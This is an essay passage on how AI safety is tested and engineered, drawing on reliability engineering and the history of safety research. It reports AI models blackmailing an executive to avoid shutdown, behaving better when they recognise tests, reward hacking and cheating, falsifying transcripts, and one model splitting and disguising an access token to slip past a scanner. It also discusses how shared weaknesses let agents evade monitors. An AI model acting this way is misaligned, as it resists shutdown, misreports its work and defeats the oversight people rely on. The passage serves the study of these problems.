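The freeway incidents show the strength and the limits of the ordinary method. Nobody was hurt, the failures were easy to see, and a regulator could take the cars off the roads where they were failing while they kept running elsewhere. But a good record on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane, and the first repair failed.

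Waymo is still the best example of an AI system that became safer through testing, gradual release and repair. The project began in 2009, and the work has taken 17 years. Its success shows that people can make a machine-learning system reliable in a dangerous job.

It is much weaker evidence about general agents. Drivers and driverless cars can both be judged by crashes per mile, but there is no common unit for an agent's tasks, which might include booking a flight and rewriting a company's payroll software. An agent's mistake may also go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's did, and be repeated by thousands of copies, whereas a car's mistakes are usually visible within seconds and a crash harms only the people nearby.

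Updates also complicate testing. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post on testing driverless cars, points out that developers revise the software too often for any one version to cover hundreds of millions of miles. Miles driven by earlier versions still count because each revision closely resembles the last. That resemblance is less safe to assume for a new AI model, which may be much more capable or persistent than the one it replaces.

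### Models that recognise a test

Patients know they are in a drug trial, so researchers hide from them whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. AI developers have a harder version of this problem because an AI model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested.

The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing but badly once it has the opportunity. Even if such a model passed three million trials, the results would not show how it would behave afterwards. The 3/*n* rule would not apply, because it assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use.

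In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

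A test can mislead if a model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. The models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded the situation was a test.

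This large difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because something else in the model's reasoning might have led to both. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, tested for causation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, and unawareness made them more common. So part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests, and the experiment did not show how much of it would remain in ordinary use.

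Developers train models on many artificial tasks, and a model might simply learn that people expect careful behaviour in situations that look artificial. None of these models needed a long-term plan to deceive anyone. The result is much the same for someone relying on the test, but a learned habit would be easier to repair than a hidden aim.

Models have also adapted their behaviour to monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its long-running model tried to retrieve other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them only when the program ran. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A model that did the same without saying so would have been harder to catch.

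### Cheating rates

Much of the recent testing concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it. Models can learn to do this during training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a computer can check. The US standards agency NIST explains that badly designed tasks can also reward solutions nobody intended. For example, a programming model might learn to alter the test for a program instead of fixing the program.

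To measure reward hacking, researchers leave a shortcut in a task and see whether the model takes it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could, for example, skip a check or tamper with the code that evaluated their work. Longer chains of tasks represented the longer jobs that agents do in practice.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them more independent than a developer's own tests. It also develops safety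 tests with Nvidia, whose models are among those it ranks.

Even the lowest rate may be too high for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If a model cheats at 0.8% of independent opportunities, its chance of cheating at least once in 100 is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

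The rates also depend heavily on the test, so nobody can yet quote a model's cheating rate the way doctors quote the rate of a side effect. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its own measure, CheatBench, in the autumn of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11% of the time, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models know people are monitoring them, and that evading the monitors can be the most efficient way to earn a reward.

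The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in hacking tests where the rules explicitly prohibited some actions. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and researchers checked its judgements against cases of cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor could miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower limits. All five leading models cheated. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

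A high cheating rate on these tests is easier to interpret than a low one. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs has a serious fault, whether or not it recognises the tests. One that cheats in 0.8% may cheat just as rarely in actual use, or it may recognise the tests and behave better on them. The differences between companies still suggest that developers can reduce reward hacking, and buyers can reasonably prefer models with lower rates.

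### Examining the model's internals

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that deception is an engineering problem depends partly on testers being able to examine a model's internals. If testers could read a model's intentions directly, it would matter much less whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

Early experiments support this reply. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained simple statistical detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of a Llama model. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. But the researchers had to know which answers were deceptive to check this, and they judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

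Sam Marks and colleagues tried a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit faults in its reward system and conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Outside evaluators often have only that kind of access, so the result is a good argument for giving them more. The experiment did not test whether the teams would have found an aim that had arisen by accident if the organisers had not told them to look for one.

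Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This kind of experiment, which has no equivalent in drug trials, lets testers estimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much of the relevant activity they can find.

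For now, ordinary monitoring catches a lot of misbehavior by AI agents. Of the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue includes only deception that somebody discovered, and agents in the Hugging Face attack did falsify parts of their transcripts.

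Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that deception is an engineering problem, but engineers have not yet solved it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of seeing inside a model depends partly on how much people invest in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A company can sell a model with a low cheating rate without knowing why the rate is low, so the market alone may not pay for the research that would explain it.

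## Specifications, calculated risk and safety margins

Engineers cannot launch millions of spacecraft or run millions of reactors to show by testing alone that failures are rare. They therefore calculate how a system will behave from what they know about its parts, and use tests largely to check the calculation. If AI developers could do the same, they would depend much less on catching a model's misbehavior when it occurs.

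### How engineers get something right the first time

Steven Byrnes, whose colleagues worked on the solar-probe component and on guidance systems for missiles launched from submarines, describes their method in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

Engineers begin by stating exactly what a device must do. A sensor might have to report one quantity every ten milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits. They list the conditions in which the device must work, such as temperatures, vibrations and enemy interference. Then they build a model that predicts how the whole device will perform from the properties of its parts, including how often each part fails and what happens when it does.

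Tests check the model as well as the device, as they did for the solar probe. If the model predicts that a bracket will bend by 2 millimetres under a certain load but it bends by 3, the engineers look for the reason before trusting the model about loads they cannot test, even though the bracket did not break.

Margins and redundancy protect against the errors that remain. An engineer who expects a load of one tonne may design a bracket to hold two, and add a second bracket in case the first breaks. The model shows where the device needs such precautions and how large they should be. A wrong prediction can use up the margin, as when CFM underestimated the stress on its fan blades.

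Engineers also distinguish verification, which compares a program with its specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people need. Much of alignment resembles validation. The robot that steals paperclips to save time would pass verification but fail validation.

### Achiam and Byrnes on writing the specification

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about an AI catastrophe were wrong to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called this rejection "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a written specification, even if producing it was "like pulling teeth". He imagined hundreds of pages describing, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error would be acceptable.

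Byrnes, one of the people Achiam was addressing, answered that nobody could write such a document for the kind of AI that worries him. An engineer can specify that a bridge must stay up and sway no more than a certain amount in given traffic and wind. But suppose someone wants an AI to make $250 billion by founding a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had yet thought of one. An AI like this would be valuable because it could find things to do that its owners had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance.

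Byrnes objects to relying on a list of prohibitions, though this looks easier and the law already provides such a list. He argues that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit, a single entry saying "Don't do bad things" should work as well as 300 pages.

The point about loopholes is strong, but the one about the single entry is overstated. Even a conscientious new accountant has to read the tax code to know the rules, and a well-meaning AI would similarly have to learn how its developers want it to answer medical questions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that AI companies already write long specifications covering such cases. Writing these specifications is a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT, and they get longer as the models become more capable. So developers are already doing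 something close to what Achiam proposed, and it helps with today's models.

The 2026 incidents nevertheless support Byrnes on the larger question. OpenAI's long-running model and the models in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests broke instructions that were clear enough. The developers had no reliable way to make the models follow those instructions, and a longer document would not have provided one.

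Byrnes blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing ahead without high-reliability engineering. He suspects a useful specification would describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he does not know how to write one or test a model against it. He and Achiam therefore agree on the standard AI should meet but disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to apply it.

### Specifying what must not happen

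Another commenter proposes a method from Nancy Leveson, an MIT computer scientist who studies accidents in complex systems. Engineers who use it identify the outcomes they have to prevent, and then the states in which only luck prevents them, instead of trying to specify every correct action. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, then having the device outdoors in a thunderstorm is an unsafe state, even if no lightning comes.

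This approach would have suited the hacking tests of 2026 well. For an agent trained to break into computers, having a route to the open internet is an unsafe state. OpenAI and Anthropic could have checked for such a route without predicting what the agents would do with it.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 talk named after Leveson's book, applies her approach to the companies and governments that oversee AI. At the AI Security Institute, the speaker had modelled the loss of control over AI. On this view, anyone responsible for keeping a system safe must be able to observe it, understand what they see, decide what to do and act on the decision. Losing any one of these abilities is itself a hazard. An AI company observes its agents mainly through logs, so it can't see what an agent is doing if the agent falsifies them. A regulator might receive accurate logs but have too few staff to analyse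 them.

According to the talk, the main difficulty in using this approach for AI is that a capable AI, unlike a stuck valve, could act on any part of the system that oversees it, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or influencing a law. Engineers would have to anticipate unsafe states that an AI created on purpose, which would require knowing a good deal about its aims and abilities. Leveson's approach makes the specification much shorter, but engineers would still need to understand the system.

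Some protections require less understanding of the AI. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and has no connection to any network. The switch is far simpler than the AI, so engineers could make it reliable with ordinary methods. It would protect people only if they recognised the danger in time and the AI had not copied itself elsewhere.

A systems safety engineer who has built safety cases and attended failure-site investigations, and who also campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, criticizes both professions. Many safety engineers underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume their methods will transfer unchanged, and some deny that there is a problem. AI safety researchers rightly reject that assumption, but some then discard everything the older field knows about gathering evidence, challenging designers and deciding who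 may stop a project. The engineer's work on autonomous machines supports both criticisms. Designers have to assume that a machine will interpret every instruction in the most inconvenient way, a problem familiar to anyone who studies misalignment. They also can't list every situation in advance, so they restrict where the machine may operate and add several layers of control.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

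Engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment to judge how many layers are enough, by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to an accident. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method gained prominence during NASA's Apollo programme. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to use it to calculate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex machine.

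*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of diagram that the study used. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from the first thing to go wrong and works forwards, with a branch wherever a safety system may succeed or fail.

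Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 100 years on average. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start on 1 occasion in 1,000. The core overheats only if the outside power and both generators fail. If the generators fail independently, the chance of this in any one year is

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000.

No one could confirm an accident risk of one in 100 million a year by watching reactors, because the 3/*n* rule would require 300 million years of operation without an accident. But engineers can test a generator by starting it 3,000 times. The method is attractive for rare disasters because it calculates their probability from several tests that engineers can actually run.

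It also depends heavily on the word "independently". A flood could disable both generators at once, as the tsunami of 2011 did to most of those at Fukushima Daiichi. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, lists other things that two barriers might share, including a sensor, a power supply, software and a maintenance procedure. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause disables both generators when the plant needs them, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that each fails for its own reasons otherwise. The chance that both fail is then

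*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂.

If a tenth of each generator's failures have a shared cause, *c* is 1 in 10,000, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are each about 9 in 10,000. The product of *q*₁ and *q*₂ is less than one in a million, so *c* accounts for almost all of the chance that both generators fail. The chance of an accident rises to about one in a million per year, a hundred times the first answer, although neither generator has become less reliable.

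Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. It is still the default way of treating the problem in industrial safety standards, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The same arithmetic shows how much different precautions would help:

| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails when needed | Chance of an accident per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators, no shared causes | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
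| Two generators, 1 failure in 200 shared | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 17 million |
| Two generators, 1 failure in 10 shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The same, plus a third generator with the same weakness | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The same two, plus an unrelated barrier that fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Adding a third excellent generator in the same basement makes a plant only slightly safer, while adding a mediocre barrier of a different kind makes it ten times safer.

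### AI defences built from similar models

OpenAI's layered protection is a form of defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the layers fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten, and the money spent on nine of them is wasted.

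To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model learning to deceive early in training or a sudden jump in ability. Three of the techniques are practical to use with today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, train it on another AI's ratings, or have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Having AIs debate in front of a judge and adjusting the internal activity associated with ideas such as honesty are less established techniques, but they seem to complement each other better. The comparison rests on reasoning, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

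Experiments on AI errors give some reason for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

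Using more copies helps very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey sampling. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*, then *n* reviewers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model in forecasting. At that level, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies would be worth 1.5.

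Buying models from different companies may not solve this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). However, good forecasters would show some of this correlation even if they worked independently, because two who both give an event a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that many models get hard questions wrong anyway, so the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

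That lowers the estimate of how much AI models have in common, but it shouldn't much reassure someone relying on them for safety. An attack that two monitors both miss gets through whether they miss it because it is hard to spot or because they share a design fault. Software engineers learned this before modern AI. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, Leveson and a colleague, John Knight, examined 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

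Suppose an agent's developer uses two AI monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1 time in a million. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, for illustration, that an AI auditor and an agent built on the same family of models have 90% of their misses in common. If the two monitors shared that fraction of their misses, both would miss about 9 in 10,000 dangerous actions, and the second monitor would catch only a tenth of what the first one missed. Nobody has measured the share for real monitors facing dangerous actions.

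The calculation may still be too optimistic. Unlike a flood, a capable agent could look for an action that all its monitors overlook, or persuade a monitor built from the same model to cooperate. Such an agent could exploit even a small shared weakness every time. Developers would get more protection from layers that work differently from one another, such as an AI monitor, a sandbox with no internet connection and a person who approves important actions.

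Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about research. They would often favour a technique that fails in different ways from existing ones, even if it fails more often on its own. Some of the most distinctive candidates would make AI less capable or more expensive. They doubt that companies in a race would accept this, but think publicly funded projects might.

### Safety cases and limits on risk

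In several dangerous industries, a company must make a safety case before using a system. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. For a test of AI agents' hacking skills, the main claim might be that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. Supporting claims might be that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that a monitor would stop an agent before it did damage. Reviewers can then challenge the claim with the weakest evidence. A reviewer who had asked OpenAI or Anthropic for evidence about the sandbox might have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

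A safety case does not have to include an estimate of how likely an accident is, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it is not meant to cover every risk. They would draw some of its evidence from probabilistic risk assessment. Lawmakers have moved only partly toward this approach. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models calls for companies to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. California's law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability.

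Older industries set a limit on acceptable risk. American regulators want the chance of core damage at a reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, according to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, reports that the largest single risk well-run oil and gas companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, and the astronauts know the risk.

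The engineer then applies the same scale to AI, using a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction. An oil company that faced such a figure would stop work at once. The comparison is rough, as the engineer admits, because the survey covers a whole field over many years and leaves out the benefits of AI. It also relies on opinions rather than the decades of records available for refineries. But even if the experts' estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be far above anything industry accepts for a disaster of that size.

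Companies in mature industries also estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after they have taken precautions. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such an estimate by December 2025. The engineer guesses that a very large investment in alignment research would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of about ten, and that an international ban on superintelligence would cut it by a factor of ten to a hundred. No calculation supports these numbers, but funders need estimates in this form, of how much risk each measure would remove.

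Meeting a strict limit would probably also slow developers down. An engineer with long experience of large cloud systems commented on Byrnes's essay that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last. Much of the sacrifice lies in leaving out features that are too complicated to prove correct and making changes more slowly. AI companies that release a new model every few months would find the slower pace especially hard to accept.

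### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT have tried to estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They call it the Compton constant, after the Manhattan Project leader said to have set a limit on the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. In their paper (Engels et al.), they give Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, and call the story apocryphal.

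Their method concerns scalable oversight, in which a weaker but trusted AI supervises a stronger one. They had language models play four games, each with a "Guard" trying to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one, the Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the Guard had to find it. In another, the Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a company. The researchers rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and compared those ratings with a score for the model's general ability. They could then use the relationship between the two to predict how often a Guard would beat a Houdini more capable than any they had tested.

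They also calculated the best way to supervise in stages, where each AI that passes inspection becomes the Guard for a slightly stronger one. Every stage must succeed, so their chances of success are multiplied together. When the final AI was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% with the malicious programs and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so even the debate result is poor.

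Engels and colleagues make clear that their figures do not estimate the real risk. The models were following orders to deceive, and role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping. The models' malicious programs were often obvious to people. The paper's main contribution is a procedure that others can repeat with more realistic tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommended this kind of work, asking researchers to estimate how likely each promising way of controlling AI is to succeed.

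The paper also gives a formula for how quickly risk builds up over repeated tests, the process that Marks described. If every test carries the same chance *p* of permanent failure, the number of tests before the odds of having kept control fall to one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*).

The chance of survival falls to half after between six and seven tests if *p* is 10%, and after about 69 if *p* is 1%. If each new generation of AI counted as a test, a 10% risk per generation would bring the chance of survival below half within seven generations. Releasing new generations less often would delay that point, even if *p* stayed the same.

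### What blocks a credible number

Estimates of the Compton constant vary widely. According to Engels and colleagues, Yann LeCun considers the probability of losing control negligible, Dario Amodei puts it at 10–20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is high enough to make losing control the default outcome. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out why AI risk models cannot yet settle such disagreements.

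The hardest problem is checking the risk estimates. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the probability of losing control as indeterminate and finds only weak evidence for most of the steps by which control might be lost. It argues that the uncertainty is large enough to justify continued research, whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

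Another problem is that risk estimates can miss scenarios. A reactor has a fixed set of pipes, pumps and valves, so engineers can list most of the ways it could fail. A general AI has no such parts list, and it might fail in a way its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An estimate that leaves out scenarios also leaves out their risk, so several experts at the workshop regarded current estimates as lower limits, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

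Most AI risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, the same assumption that made the reactor look a hundred times safer than it was. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because a calculation with 5 inputs has 10 pairs to consider and one with 10 inputs has 45. Researchers have little data on any of these pairs, so they often ask experts, but few people know both AI and the relevant danger well. Some researchers now ask language models to act as the experts, so they rely on the judgement of the kind of system whose risk they are trying to estimate.

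Wisakanto and colleagues respond by asking for less precision. In their version of probabilistic risk assessment, developers work through an AI's abilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace how each might lead to harm. Assessors then place each risk in a band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and write down their assumptions. The band can still be wrong, but others can see why the assessors chose it and what evidence would change it.

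Even poor estimates can help people choose between precautions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage from AI but the same ranking of which precautions would prevent more of it. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The agreement is convincing only if the models rest on different assumptions. If both treat AI monitors as independent, for example, both will overestimate the benefit of adding another one.

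## Who paid for earlier safety research, and why

Governments paid for research into steam boiler explosions, nuclear reactor safety and air accidents, while drug companies pay for their own trials. The difference depends mostly on who gains from the results and who suffers if nobody does the work. AI companies will pay for alignment research themselves if it is like a drug trial, but much of it will need public or charitable money if it is like the boiler research.

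### Exploding steamboats

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, Congress considered banning high-pressure steamboat engines, but it had almost no information about boilers, and the proposal failed.

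The Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists, offered a silver medal in 1827 to anyone who could make boilers less likely to explode. Nobody won it, and in 1830 the institute set up a committee to study explosions. The institute had just asked donors to pay for costly tests of waterpower, so the committee decided it could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

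In February 1830, a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find a remedy. Ingham first sent two investigators to question steamboat owners, who told them it was none of the government's business. Then he read in a newspaper about the Franklin Institute's committee on boiler explosions and offered to pay for experiments. This was the first private research the federal government paid for. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised the experiments, asked for about $1,500.

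The work took nearly seven years. The researchers heated boilers of glass and iron, measured how heat weakened different metals, and blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although one respected engineer had argued that the water would turn instantly into steam and burst the boiler. They also burst a boiler by raising the pressure gradually, which steamboat crews had believed was safe.

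The institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. The House of Representatives resisted until April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law that followed was weak. It required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for, and their only income was a $5 fee from each boat's owner.

In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law that put the government in charge of inspections. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots.

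To find out what made steamboats safer, Langlois and his colleagues measured explosions per person-mile travelled. The rate fell from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 6 in 1851, as craftsmen gradually improved boilers, for example by adding a separate pump that kept the water level up while a boat was docked. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law did. The explosion rate was less than a quarter of the rate expected from the earlier trend in 1853, and about 60% of it in 1860.

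Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have saved more lives by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. Their figures give this only weak support. The institute printed 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000, but the analysis found no significant change in the explosion rate until the 1852 law. The research probably mattered less directly, by giving Congress some of the knowledge of boilers it had lacked in 1824.

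### Reactors too large for the old assumptions

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its spending on safety research rose from about $24 million in the 1963 financial year to an estimated $35.4 million in 1966, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commissioners mainly wanted to prove that reactors were safe enough to build in cities.

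Engineers had expected the thick building around a small reactor to contain even the worst accident. By the mid-1960s, power companies were ordering much larger reactors, and the AEC's safety advisers were no longer sure the building would hold. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the core might melt through its floor. Safety therefore depended on emergency pumps that would flood the core with water, and nobody had tested such a system realistically.

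The industry showed little interest in studying the worst failures. In 1965 the advisers asked for more research on the risk that the steel vessel around the core might break. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made these vessels, replied that the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". If the company believed this, it had no reason to pay for that research.

The AEC planned to test a loss of cooling water in LOFT, a special reactor in Idaho. When Congress authorised the project in 1963, the estimated cost was $17.6 million. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the estimate had risen to $35 million by June 1970. The reactor was also years behind schedule. Poor management was partly to blame, but the AEC had also moved money from LOFT and other safety projects to the breeder reactor, a new design it was eager to develop. According to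 Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, managers held back some of LOFT's money even after Congress had approved it. The AEC's regulators needed the test results to judge new plants but had no research budget of their own. In *Reactor Safety Research* (1969), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that safety funding for the next two years would be well below what the AEC thought necessary.

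A much smaller experiment finally produced results in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers heated a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the water escape through a break, and then pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that emergency cooling would fail, but the result cast doubt on the calculations engineers had relied on.

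The AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to a shorter history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 1971 the AEC issued temporary rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power. After two years of public hearings, it announced new requirements in December 1973.

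Congress later split up the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office. By 1986 the commission was sponsoring most federal research on nuclear safety, with a budget of about $108 million that year, according to the National Academies.

### Aviation safety after 1997

In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off the coast of New York, killing all 230 people on board. President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security. American airlines were already very safe, but their accident rate had barely changed for two decades, while traffic kept growing. The commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing projection that unless the rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The report called for the United States to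 cut its rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years.

NASA responded with a research programme costing about $500 million over five years. It took the whole sum from aviation research that it considered less important, as FlightGlobal reported, and did not ask Congress for more money. The programme had about $80 million a year in 2001, according to *Aviation Safety Research Is Alive at NASA*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, and $60.1 million in the 2010 financial year.

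The researchers worked on ways to detect turbulence, models of how crews make mistakes, and cockpit displays that would show pilots the ground in fog or darkness (NASA, 2000). They also dropped a small aircraft from 150 feet to see whether design changes would help people survive a crash. *The NASA Aviation Safety Program* (Shin, 2000) explains that NASA usually took an invention only as far as a working prototype and relied on the FAA and industry to put it into use.

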